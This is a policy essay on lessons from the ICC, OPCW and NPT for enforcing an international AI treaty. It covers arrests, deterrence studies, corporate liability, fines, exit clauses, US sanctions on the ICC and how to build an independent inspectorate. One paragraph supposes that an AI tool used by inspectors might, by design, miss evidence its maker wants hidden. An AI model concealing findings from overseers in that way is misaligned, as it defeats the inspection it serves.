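Other arrests followed a similar loss of protection. Ivory Coast surrendered its former president Laurent Gbagbo in 2011, months after forces loyal to the election's winner captured him. El Hishri was in Germany when police arrested him on a secret warrant in July 2025. According to Akane, El Hishri's trial, due to open in May 2027, will be the first to result from the Security Council's 2011 referral of Libya.

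Outside pressure can also make a government less willing to protect a suspect. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had no police force either, but by 2011 none of the 161 people it had indicted was still at large. Peacekeeping troops made some of the arrests in Bosnia. The United States tied aid to cooperation with the tribunal, and the European Union tied progress towards membership to it. Serbia handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, in June 2001, a day before a donors' conference pledged more than a billion dollars to the country.

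For an AI agreement, this suggests making something governments want, such as a supply of chips, conditional on their help with arrests and evidence. This would work least well against the countries that make the chips.

### Evidence that the court deters

In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons made the first systematic statistical attempt to answer that question. They distinguish two ways the court might deter leaders. Leaders may fear a trial, in The Hague or at home, or they may fear losing the support of citizens, donors and allies who care about the law.

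Jo and Simmons studied deliberate killings of civilians by government forces and rebels between 1989 and 2011 in countries with a history of civil war. Their models relate the number of deaths each year to whether the state had joined the ICC, how active the court was and whether national law covered the same crimes, adjusting for other likely causes such as the type of government and the intensity of fighting. Governments that had joined killed fewer civilians than the models would otherwise predict. The evidence for rebels was weaker, and the effect was mostly limited to groups that wanted recognition and so had a reputation to protect.

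The study can't rule out that governments joined because they already meant to behave better. If a government ratifies as its civil war winds down, killings will fall whether or not the court deters anyone. The adjustments reduce this problem but can't remove it, because nobody can measure a government's intentions directly. The death counts also rely heavily on news reports, which miss many killings in places journalists can't reach.

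The data also end before the court's first verdict, in March 2012, so Jo and Simmons were measuring the effect of a new court before anyone knew how it would perform. Governments have since watched al-Bashir travel freely and the cases against Kenya's president and deputy president collapse, and this may have weakened the effect. Duterte's trial could strengthen it again, at least among leaders who expect to lose power one day.

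A warrant can also do harm, because a leader who faces trial in The Hague after a peace deal has a reason to keep fighting. Alyssa Prorok, in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017), found that ICC involvement tended to prolong civil wars where leaders had little reason to fear punishment at home. The effect weakened as the risk of domestic punishment rose, since those leaders were already in danger of punishment without the ICC.

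The evidence suggests that the court deters some people, mainly those who depend on others' good opinion or might have to leave office. Most managers of AI companies are probably more like that group than like warlords, because they travel, own property abroad and need investors. That is a guess by analogy, though, because neither study looked at corporate crime.

### Obliging states to punish their own companies

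Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the ICC jurisdiction only over natural persons, so it cannot try companies. France proposed including companies at the 1998 conference that drafted the statute. The proposal failed partly because many countries did not recognise corporate crime in their own law, and complementarity would have made little sense if national courts could not try a company first. The Prosecutor could charge a director who helped to commit a war crime, but the company would keep its money and equipment.

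The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches companies through national law. Article VII requires each state party to pass criminal laws that extend to its citizens' conduct anywhere in the world, and to help other states parties with their investigations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to cover conduct abroad applies only to natural persons. A state must prosecute a citizen who makes nerve gas in another country, but it need not prosecute a company that does so. An AI agreement that copied this clause would leave a large gap, because a company can set up a subsidiary abroad and rent a data centre there. The agreement could close the gap by extending the duty to companies headquartered in the country and the subsidiaries they control.

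National prosecutions for supplying chemical weapons programmes have been few, but some have succeeded. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s, and Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas made from it against Iranians and Kurds. In 2005 an ordinary Dutch court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and his final sentence was sixteen and a half years. No international body could have tried the case.

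In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of shipping chemicals to Syria without the required licences between 2014 and 2016. The cargo included 168 tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. Two managers received suspended sentences. Prosecutors had to prove only that the companies lacked a licence, not that anybody had made sarin. An AI agreement could similarly make it a crime to train a large model without a licence, whatever the model could do.

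These laws work only if governments pass them and want to apply them. About a third of the Convention's members still lack some or all of the basic legislation. Many are small countries with little chemical industry, so the gap matters less than it seems. A similar gap in AI law would matter much more in a small country with cheap electricity and several large data centres.

Bribery is a closer commercial comparison. Under the OECD's 1997 convention, members must punish their companies for bribing officials abroad, even if the country where it happened does nothing. Other members review how each country applies the law. The German engineering group Siemens agreed in 2008 to pay about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities over bribes in many countries. American prosecutors could act because Siemens had listed its shares in New York. In February 2025, however, President Trump ordered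 a pause in new American investigations of foreign bribery, arguing that they put American companies at a disadvantage. A government that sees AI as a race could suspend enforcement of AI rules for the same reason.

### A court that could try a company

The Rome Statute does not give the ICC jurisdiction over companies. In 2014, the African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol to create a regional criminal court, and Article 46C of the protocol would give that court jurisdiction over companies.

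The main difficulty in trying a company is proving intent, because a company has no mind and each employee may know only part of what happened. The protocol allows judges to infer intent from company policy, and to infer the policy itself if it is the most reasonable explanation of the company's conduct. A company can also count as knowing something when the information is spread among several employees. The individuals involved can still be prosecuted if the company is convicted.

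These rules would apply quite well to an AI company. One team might order the chips, a second run the training and a third see alarming test results. Under a rule that required one guilty person, each team could plausibly say that it did not know enough. Article 46C would let the judges combine what the teams knew.

Nobody has tested the rules, because the protocol needs 15 ratifications to take effect and is far from getting them. The protocol would also give serving heads of state and senior officials immunity, which many human rights groups oppose. The nearest precedent is a small case from 2016, in which the UN-backed Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt for publishing details of secret witnesses and fined it €6,000.

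### Pearce's argument for the ICC model

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, applies the ICC's example to AI. Pearce imagines that states have already agreed to limit AI development, for instance with a cap on compute. Pearce argues that the usual comparison with arms control has a weakness, because weapons treaties bind governments, while private companies and individual researchers would be the ones to break an AI limit. Designers should therefore also study the ICC, the main international body that enforces rules against individuals.

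Pearce wants to borrow the principle of complementarity to avoid designing a system of jurisdiction from scratch. National authorities would deal with their own companies first, and an international body would step in if those authorities failed. Washington and Beijing would probably find this easier to accept than a body that dealt with their companies directly.

It would also let them protect those companies. The British case shows that a state with competent lawyers can investigate for years, prosecute nobody and still pass the test. An AI agreement would need a stricter test, with a deadline and an agreed minimum for the investigation, such as access to the training records and a published decision. The agreement should also pause the disputed training run while national and international authorities argue over who handles the case. Afghanistan's request held up the Prosecutor for about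 two and a half years, while a training run may take only 90 days.

The second thing to borrow is the cooperation system in Part 9. A Canadian company might rent chips in Malaysia and employ engineers in Poland, so investigators in one country would need records, searches and witnesses in the others. Pearce argues that even a demanding enforcement mechanism would be ineffective if it could not compel third parties to help.

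Al-Bashir, Putin and Netanyahu each visited ICC member states without being arrested, which shows how little effect the duty to cooperate with the court has had when complying would anger a powerful government. But most requests in an AI case would be for evidence such as electricity bills or server logs, not for the arrest of a president, and governments routinely exchange such evidence in fraud cases. Enforcement would be weakest where a government regarded the company as a national asset.

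Pearce's most original point concerns the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", through which a company could do forbidden work where the rules are weak and then sell the results where they are strong. No national regulator can be expected to check everything a multinational does in every country, so Pearce proposes some international oversight of developers. The problem is real, but the ICC is a poor model for solving it because the court investigates past crimes in particular places and does not monitor companies. A shared register of large training runs, which regulators could check before allowing a model onto their market, would do more to close the loophole.

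Pearce concedes that the ICC tries individuals, whereas AI enforcement would probably target companies, that building a forbidden model may seem much less heinous than genocide, and that states are unlikely to put AI under an international criminal court. The article still calls the ICC the leading example of enforcement against "non-state legal persons", a phrase that in law normally includes companies, which the court cannot try. These concessions leave a reasonable case for adding two rules from the Rome Statute to a system of fines.

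### How large a fine would have to be

Pearce points to the EU's AI Act, which places duties directly on developers, and gives the fine for certain banned uses of AI as €35 million. The maximum for a company is actually €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company that takes in €30 billion a year could be fined up to €2.1 billion.

But the 7 per cent limit applies to banned practices such as social scoring, not to training a model that is too powerful. A separate rule caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent or €15 million. For the same company, the maximum would be €900 million. Suppose it expects to earn €10 billion from a forbidden model and sees a one-in-two chance that regulators will find out. The expected fine is €450 million, but the fine itself would have to exceed €20 billion to make training the model unprofitable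 on average.

The Act does reach companies outside Europe if they put a model on the European market, which closes part of Pearce's loophole. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing a market of about 450 million people could cost more than the fine. But the Act generally wouldn't cover a company that trained a model in another country and used it only there, perhaps to speed up its own research, or a model that a government used purely for military purposes.

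Regulators could also take away what a company gained by breaking the rules. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. An AI agreement could require a company to delete the weights of a forbidden model with inspectors present. This would work better than a fine if the company expected enormous profits and no copies survived, though it would be hard to prove that none had.

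Personal liability would help with that, because an engineer who might go to prison for hiding a copy has a reason to refuse or to report it, whereas a fine falls on shareholders. States could make it a crime to order an unlicensed training run, falsify its records or keep forbidden weights, and agree to extradite suspects or try them at home. They already have this duty to "extradite or prosecute" under treaties against torture and aircraft hijacking. Such a rule could catch a company acting against its government's wishes, but if the government had ordered the run, it would not prosecute the managers or let anyone else do so.

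## Keeping members in and protecting the body from pressure

A government that expects a treaty body to rule against it can leave the treaty. It can also attack the body by withholding money, forcing out its head or punishing its staff. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons. The United States never joined the ICC, but in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the whole court, and these could stop the court from working in April 2027.

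### Exit clauses

Most treaties have an exit clause, which sets out how a member may leave and how much notice it must give.

| Treaty | Notice period | Must the state give reasons? | Whom it must notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three months | Yes | All other parties and the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes | All other parties, the OPCW's Executive Council, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council |
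| Rome Statute | One year | No | The UN Secretary-General |
| IAEA Statute | None stated | No | The United States, which keeps the treaty's official text |

A state may leave the NPT only if it judges that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. No other party can reject its reasons.

A state that gives notice of withdrawal is still bound until the notice period ends, and inspectors keep their right of access. The other parties can use that time to persuade it to stay or to prepare a response. Under the NPT they have little time. When a non-nuclear party leaves the treaty, its standard safeguards agreement ends the same day, and so does the IAEA's right to inspect under that agreement. A government can therefore build enrichment plants lawfully, under inspection, and then leave and use them for a bomb.

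### North Korea's two departures

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few weeks after the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared buildings. In May the Security Council called on it to reconsider, and China abstained rather than use its veto. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

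In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for oil shipments and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, saying that only one day of its 1993 withdrawal notice remained.

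North Korea's legal argument was weak because the NPT has no procedure for suspending a withdrawal notice. North Korea had arguably cancelled its first notice and therefore had to give the other parties a new three months' notice. But the other parties never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA Board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council took no action. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

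The three-month notice period in 1993 was useful because it led to talks and then an eight-year freeze at Yongbyon. A proper notice period in 2003 might have led to more talks. But the other parties had not agreed on a penalty for leaving, and North Korea faced few consequences for it until it had tested a bomb.

### Seven states leaving the ICC

Before 2026, only Burundi and the Philippines had left the ICC, in 2017 and 2019. Seven more states have given notice since June 2026. All seven are still among the court's 125 members because withdrawal takes a year, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026).

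| State | Start of the withdrawal | When it takes effect | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | Notice on 18 June 2026 | June 2027 | Calls the court selective and a tool of "neocolonial repression" |
| Burkina Faso and Mali | Notice on 24 June 2026 | June 2027 | The same, in a joint statement with Niger |
| Chad | Announced on 27 July 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Cites an American request to reconsider its membership |
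| Venezuela | Announced in August 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Says others use the court to disregard sovereignty and self-determination |
| Naoero, formerly Nauru | Announced in September 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Acted after President Trump urged countries to leave |
| Tajikistan | Notice on 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 | Calls the court politicised |

The dates for Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali come from JURIST's *Amnesty International warns of waning rights for victims* (2026), and Tajikistan's from the UN's formal notification, *Tajikistan* (2026).

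The military governments of Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali declared in September 2025 that they were leaving the ICC "with immediate effect" (Diakonia, *Withdrawal from the Rome Statute by the Confederation of Sahel States*, 2025), but they waited nine months to send the letters that start the year of notice. They want to set up a regional court instead. Their complaint about selective justice has some basis, since most of the ICC's early investigations were in Africa. But Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, points out that most of the African governments concerned had asked the court to step in. The three governments also have an unstated motive for leaving, because Human Rights Watch's *Sahel countries withdrawal from ICC betrays victims* (2026) accuses their forces and allied fighters of mass killings of civilians.

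Tajikistan left the ICC eight months after the court's judges criticised it for failing to arrest Putin. The Times of Central Asia's *ICC Withdrawal* reports Tajikistan's complaint that the court is politicised, although Xinhua had found no official statement from the Tajik government by 24 November. The European Union asked Tajikistan to reconsider and replied that the court does not "target sovereign states", according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of justice setback as Tajikistan withdraws from ICC* (2026).

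Leaving the ICC does not protect a government from being held to account for what it did as a member. ICC judges authorised an investigation of Burundi on 25 October 2017, two days before its withdrawal took effect, and Duterte is on trial for killings from before the Philippines left. The Venezuelan investigation will also continue. Leaving does protect a government for what it does afterwards. The ICC will have no jurisdiction over a massacre committed in Niger after June 2027 unless the Security Council refers the situation or the suspect is a citizen of a member state.

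A year's notice also gives a government time to reconsider, or voters time to replace it. Hungary gave notice in June 2025. The opposition won the election of April 2026, and the new parliament voted to stay in the court. Under the NPT's three-month rule, Hungary would have been out by September 2025 and would have had to rejoin.

### The American campaign against the court

The first Trump administration sanctioned two ICC officials in 2020 because of the court's investigation in Afghanistan, and President Joe Biden lifted the sanctions the following year. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203. It allows the government to freeze the assets of foreigners who take part in ICC action against Americans, or against citizens of certain allies such as Israel, when the accused person's country has not consented. It also bars those foreigners from entering the United States.

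The government applied the order first to the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, and then to his two deputies and a growing number of judges, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. By October 2026 it had listed 17 "persons" (a term that also covers organisations), according to *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on the sanctions law blog Mr. Sanctions.

American sanctions can badly affect a judge in The Hague who owns nothing in the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who helped approve the warrant for Netanyahu, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. European banks also avoid customers on the American sanctions list, because the banks need access to the dollar system.

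In July 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to "dismantle the threat" from the ICC. Quell reports that he promised to press the court's members to leave, sanction organisations that work with it and ban its staff from travelling to the United States. The State Department said it would appeal to countries that benefit from American military protection. An American official called Chad's government on 23 July, and four days later Chad announced that it would leave.

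The diplomatic part of the campaign has had modest results. Four of 125 members have started to leave since July, and only Chad openly named an American request as the reason. The court was investigating Venezuela, which was also in the middle of American-backed political talks after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January. Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026) reports that other leaders defended the court when Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that countries should leave at once.

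The financial part is more dangerous. On 9 October 2026 the Treasury put the ICC itself on its main sanctions list. Rubio said the aim was "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The listing freezes any court property that is in the United States or held by Americans or American companies, and forbids them to deal with the court without a licence. Violators face up to 20 years in prison, according to DAWN (2026), a campaign group suing the administration over the sanctions.

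The Treasury issued four licences on the same day. The main one lets the court's suppliers and banks keep it running for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The others cover information technology, pensions and people held in the court's cells. The State Department said the 180 days were meant to give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns.

### Whether the court may try Americans

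The United States argues that a treaty can't bind a country that never consented to it, so the ICC has no right to try Americans or Israelis. The ICC replies that its authority comes from the country where the crime took place. A Dutch court doesn't need Washington's permission to try an American who kills somebody in Amsterdam, and by joining the ICC, the Netherlands has agreed that the ICC may also try certain crimes committed there.

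The court has the better argument for ordinary crimes committed on a member's territory. The American position is stronger when the suspect acted on a government's orders, because the courts of one country have traditionally been reluctant to judge the official acts of another. Gaza is also disputed because the ICC accepts Palestine as a member, but the United States and Israel do not recognise it as a state. American governments have also been inconsistent. In 2023 President Biden called the court's warrant for Putin justified, although Russia isn't a member.

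If an AI agreement applied to everything on its members' territory, inspectors could enter an American company's data centre in Malaysia even if the United States had stayed out. Washington would probably raise the same objection.

### The members' answer

The Bureau, the committee that acts for the Assembly of States Parties between sessions, said it "regrets" the October sanctions and called for their immediate revocation. Jimenez Martinez (2026), in *Regret Is Not a Defence*, criticised this response as too mild.

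The full Assembly met in The Hague from 30 November and on 7 December unanimously adopted a resolution setting up a contact group of up to 11 members, including the Netherlands, to negotiate with states outside the court. The group's first task is to get the sanctions lifted, but it can't take decisions for the other members and must report monthly, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026).

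The Assembly did not accept American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. In November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had called for the court to exempt sitting heads of state. The resolution reaffirms that the court may prosecute them.

Members could hardly have met that demand by April, even if they had wanted to, because exempting heads of state would require amending the Rome Statute. Such an amendment takes effect only a year after seven eighths of the members, or 110 of 125, have ratified it. The contact group may therefore achieve the most by persuading Washington to extend the licence.

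Reuters also reports that ICC judges have closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have looked at American troops. The judges may have had sound legal reasons, but a court under this much pressure will find it hard to convince people that the pressure did not influence their decision.

### Convictions in Moscow and misconduct in The Hague

Russia has used its own criminal law against the court's officials. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight ICC judges in their absence over the warrant for Putin, and sentenced them to up to 15 years in prison. Akane was one of the eight, so both Russia and the United States have punished the court's president for its work. The Russian convictions limit where the judges can safely travel, but the American sanctions affect their daily lives more because the United States, unlike Russia, has power over the companies that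 issue their credit cards.

The court also had a serious internal failure. An employee accused Khan of sexual misconduct, which he denied, and he went on leave in May 2025 while UN investigators examined the complaint. His two deputies, who have been under American sanctions since that August, ran the office in his absence. In 2026 the court removed him for misconduct, which the Rome Statute allows only if more than half of all members vote for it in a secret ballot.

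Khan's removal damaged the court's credibility when it most needed its members' support, and some of his defenders linked the accusation to the Israeli warrants. But protecting him from a complaint because he had powerful enemies would have left the court worse off. An international body needs to protect its officials from governments that dislike their decisions, while also protecting staff from misconduct by those officials.

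### How the OPCW lost its first director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. Its members re-elected him in 2000, a year before his first term was due to end. In early 2002 the United States began a campaign to remove him, accusing him of mismanagement and a confrontational style. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq's membership would have led to OPCW inspections there while the United States was making its case for war.

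An American motion of no confidence in the director failed in the Executive Council in March. It got 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions, well short of the required two thirds of the Council's members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where abstentions don't count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed the director by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. About a third of the organisation's members had voted for the dismissal. The same voting rule later made it possible to set up the attribution team.

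In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at the OPCW, ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation. It held that member states can't dismiss the head of an international organisation at will, because that would leave the organisation open to political pressure. The ruling came 15 months after the dismissal, when a successor was already in office, so it protected later directors more than Bustani himself.

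The United States also opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA director who had disputed US claims about Iraqi nuclear weapons. Other governments didn't support the US effort, and the Board reappointed him in 2005. A powerful member can evidently force out a director only if enough others vote with it or abstain.

Governments can also weaken a body by paying late. The United States owes 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, or about €18 million for 2026, and the organisation spends around €7 million a month. If that payment arrived a year late, the OPCW would have to find more than two and a half months' spending elsewhere. As at the ICC, members lose their vote only when they are two years behind. American payments can be late without any political motive, because the country's budget year begins in October and Congress often passes its budgets late. This makes late payment a convenient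 form of pressure, since nobody can prove the motive.

### Money that a government can't block

The ICC's members have mostly paid on time, but the sanctions still threaten the court because it needs banks to hold and pay out its money. A body under such pressure has to secure both its funding and a way to spend it.

Reserves and early payment help protect an organisation from financial pressure. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the ICC had paid its staff in advance for the rest of that year, in case the United States sanctioned the whole court. This protected salaries for a few months, but an organisation can't prepay everything it needs.

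A levy on chips could replace part of the members' dues for an AI inspectorate, the body that would check compliance with an AI agreement. If the world bought five million advanced chips a year at about $30,000 each, a levy of 0.1 per cent would add $30 to the price of each chip and raise $150 million, considerably more than the OPCW's budget. But if one government collected the levy from one chip company, that government could cut off the money at any time. Several countries along the supply chain should each collect a part, and the inspectorate should keep enough in reserve to operate for a year or two without any payments.

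Banking is harder to secure. DAWN wants the EU to use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but the statute has a poor record. The EU applied it when the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, and large European companies left Iran anyway, because losing the American market would have cost them more than breaking European law. Britain, France and Germany then set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

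An account at the host country's central bank would probably work better. Commercial banks fear losing business in New York, but the US government would hesitate to cut off an ally's central bank. The parties should set up the account when they found the inspectorate, because INSTEX showed how slowly governments build such a channel in a crisis.

### Software from the companies under inspection

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, and had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never stopped its services to the court. Either way, the court had reason to worry, because it used Microsoft's programs for office work and its prosecutors kept much of their evidence in the company's cloud.

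That October, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company the German government owns. The package covers email, documents and video calls. Anyone can inspect and run open-source code, so no supplier can switch it off from another country. Moving years of video, satellite images and witness statements out of a commercial cloud is a bigger job, and the court must do it without losing evidence or breaking the record of who has handled it.

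An AI inspectorate would face a worse version of this problem. Microsoft supplies the ICC but is not a suspect there, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to check Microsoft, Google and Amazon among the first companies. If it stored its findings in their clouds, they might be able to see what it was looking for. A government could also order the companies to cut off the inspectorate's access, and they would have to obey. Chinese providers would raise the same concerns.

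The inspectorate could afford its own chips for the most important work. Repeating 1 per cent of a declared training run of 10²⁶ operations, to check that the developer described the run truthfully, would take 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100 chips working at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 29 days. At $30,000 each, they would cost $30 million, plus the building and power. The inspectorate would still have to buy from the companies that supply the AI industry, but delivered chips keep working for years, which would give it some protection if those companies stopped selling to it. For the same reason, an embargo is a slow penalty against a violator.

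It would also need software to test the models, and the best tools may come from the AI companies. An AI system that helps inspectors search a developer's code could miss things its maker would prefer to keep hidden, either by design or because of an unnoticed flaw. Inspectors should therefore use tools from at least two competing developers, preferably from different countries, and never rely on a company's own model to examine that company.

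### Staff and a safe place to work

Many of the people able to inspect a frontier developer have worked for one, own shares in one or hope to return to one. The parties could require inspectors to sell such shares and wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they have inspected. These rules would make recruitment harder still, because the companies already pay far more than an international body can.

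A treaty body also depends on its employees' home governments. American sanctions put American employees of the ICC at particular risk, because they face prison at home for doing their jobs. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked the government from applying the sanctions order to two American human rights advocates who worked with the Prosecutor's office, because it probably violated their freedom of speech, but the ruling protected only those two. A large share of the world's AI specialists are American or Chinese, so an AI agreement should forbid every party to punish inspectors, including its own citizens, for their official work. This rule would bind the United States or China only if that country joined.

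The host country matters as much as the staff. The Netherlands has generally protected the organisations in The Hague. In April 2018 it caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car next to the OPCW and expelled them. A host can also obstruct a body's work. If the ICC's members had held their 2026 Assembly in New York, US visa restrictions would have affected some delegations and campaign groups, according to Assembly of States Parties (2026).

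The Hague would be a natural seat for an AI inspectorate, but the Netherlands is home to ASML and has repeatedly adjusted its chip export rules under American pressure. Singapore has many data centres and depends on trade with both the United States and China. No suitable host is free of such ties, so two offices on different continents would be safer, each with a full copy of the records and the authority to continue alone if the other closed.

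### Obligations that outlast membership

Exit clauses would matter more in an AI agreement than in most treaties because a state could quickly use what it had gained as a member. Suppose the agreement copied the NPT's three-month notice period and a forbidden training run took 90 days. A government could give notice on 1 January, gather chips and data while still complying, start the run on 1 April and finish by the end of June. With the Rome Statute's one-year notice period, it could not lawfully finish until the end of March the following year. If it started early, it would breach the agreement while inspectors still had the right to inspect.

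Requiring a state to give notice before it leaves the NPT does not penalise it for leaving. The Security Council learned this from North Korea, and in 2009 it declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment from a buyer that leaves. Some older IAEA agreements, which cover a particular reactor or shipment rather than a country's whole programme, go further because they continue whether or not the country belongs to the NPT.

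An AI agreement could attach its obligations to chips in the same way. Every chip a country bought as a member would stay under inspection for its working life, and the supplier could demand it back if the country left. New deliveries would stop as soon as a country gave notice of withdrawal, not at the end of the notice period. A government could refuse to return the chips, as North Korea would surely have refused to hand over a reactor. But refusing would be a clear breach, and suppliers could respond without first arguing about whether the withdrawal was valid.

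Governments may hesitate to join an agreement that is so hard to leave. Countries that need foreign chips would have to accept the terms to get them. But the United States designs most of the chips and China is learning to make its own, so neither would lose much by insisting on an easier exit. The parties could make leaving easier for a state that gives a reason, such as another party's proven breach, and lets inspectors stay until they have accounted for its chips.

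## Why enforcement stalls and when penalties deter

Inspections, sanctions and exit terms deter a government only if together they make cheating not worth the risk. The condition given earlier for Wagman's pact, that the chance of detection times the loss must exceed the gain, assumed that other states would punish every breach they detected. They often don't, so a realistic test must also include the chance that a detected breach is punished.

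### A test for deterrence

A breach does not pay when

*p* × *q* × *S* > *G*

As before, *p* is the chance of detection and *G* is the gain from cheating. *S* is the violator's loss from the penalty (earlier called *L*), and *q* is the chance that detection leads to a penalty.

If inspectors would catch nine in ten breaches but only one in five detected breaches led to a penalty, *p* × *q* would be 0.18. *S* would then have to exceed about 5.6 times *G*. Perfect inspectors would lower that threshold only to 5 times *G*, while raising *q* to 0.6 with the same inspectors would lower it to about 1.9 times *G*.

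The IAEA's record is close to one in five. Its Board has referred five cases to the Security Council in which the accused state had neither confessed nor just lost a war: North Korea in 1993 and 2003, Iran in 2006 and 2026, and Syria in 2011. Only the 2006 referral of Iran led to UN sanctions before the violator had tested a bomb. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the overall chance of some penalty is higher because countries also impose their own sanctions.

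Delay weakens the threat further. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, published by the nuclear security organisation NTI, lists timely detection as a separate factor in a treaty's viability, alongside the ability to detect a breach and the response to it. Leaders care less about penalties that may arrive after they have left office. Iran's first UN sanctions and Syria's suspension each took about four years. If a leader discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a penalty four years away counts for only 66 per cent as much as an immediate one. *S* would then have to exceed 8.5 times *G*, instead of 5.6 times.

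If a violator obtains the capability a treaty prohibits, that capability may protect it from enforcement. Once North Korea had a bomb, other governments had to be more careful about how hard they pressed it.

The formula assumes that a government is one person who knows all four numbers, but real leaders guess and their ministries disagree. *S* is especially hard to predict. *A meta analysis of determinants of success and failure of economic sanctions* compared 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018 and found no consensus on how the main factors, such as trade links and the length of the sanctions, affect the outcome.

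The formula also assumes that compliant states are never penalized. If they face the same penalty with probability *f*, only the difference between the two probabilities deters, and the condition becomes (*p* × *q* − *f*) × *S* > *G*. With *f* at 0.05, the required penalty in the first example rises from 5.6 to 7.7 times *G*. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 while Iran was keeping to its nuclear deal, which will have raised other governments' estimates of *f*.

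### Why other states hold back

The formula helps to sort the reasons why cases stall, because each of them weakens a different term.

| Obstacle | What it weakens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful ally protects the violator | *q* | Russia's vetoes on investigations in Syria |
| Sanctions hurt those who impose them | *q* and *S* | Nuclear suppliers' exception for India |
| The procedure is slow | *S*, because the penalty comes late | Attribution reports three to nine years after the attacks |
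| Members fear that the violator will leave | *q* | The mild response to North Korea's notice of withdrawal in 1993 |
| Inspections would expose military secrets | *p* | Iraq between 1991 and 2003 |

An ally's protection is rarely absolute. Russia and China, for example, voted for every round of UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. But a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any sanctions against itself. Its chance of being penalized there, *q*, is therefore zero, so even a severe penalty wouldn't deter it.

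Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them, so each government may leave them to others even when all want the violator to stop. If joint sanctions would cost each of ten countries 6 and bring each one benefits worth 10, all ten gain by taking part. But if one drops out and the benefits shrink by a tenth, that country loses 1 and saves 6, so each would prefer to leave the sanctions to the other nine. Countries have less reason to drop out when a few suppliers control the trade, because each can see that the sanctions would fail without its participation.

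Members may also avoid punishing a violator so that it stays in the treaty and they can keep inspecting it. Their mild response to North Korea's withdrawal notice in 1993 was defensible, since the talks that followed produced a freeze, but it also showed other governments that threatening to leave can improve their bargaining position.

### Openness and military secrets

Inspectors who look for a banned weapon also learn other things, such as how well a country guards its bases. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. They model two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. The monitoring must be close enough to catch cheating in time, but not so close that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

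If the watching state needs inspections with a 70 per cent chance of catching a secret programme, and the other state can safely allow only inspections with a 50 per cent chance, they cannot reach a deal, although both would save money by not arming. The watching state needs closer monitoring if the weapon is quick to build, would greatly change the balance of power, or resembles civilian equipment. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the breach, because the inspected state could safely allow full access.

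Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even though they contained no weapons. Senior American officials read his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

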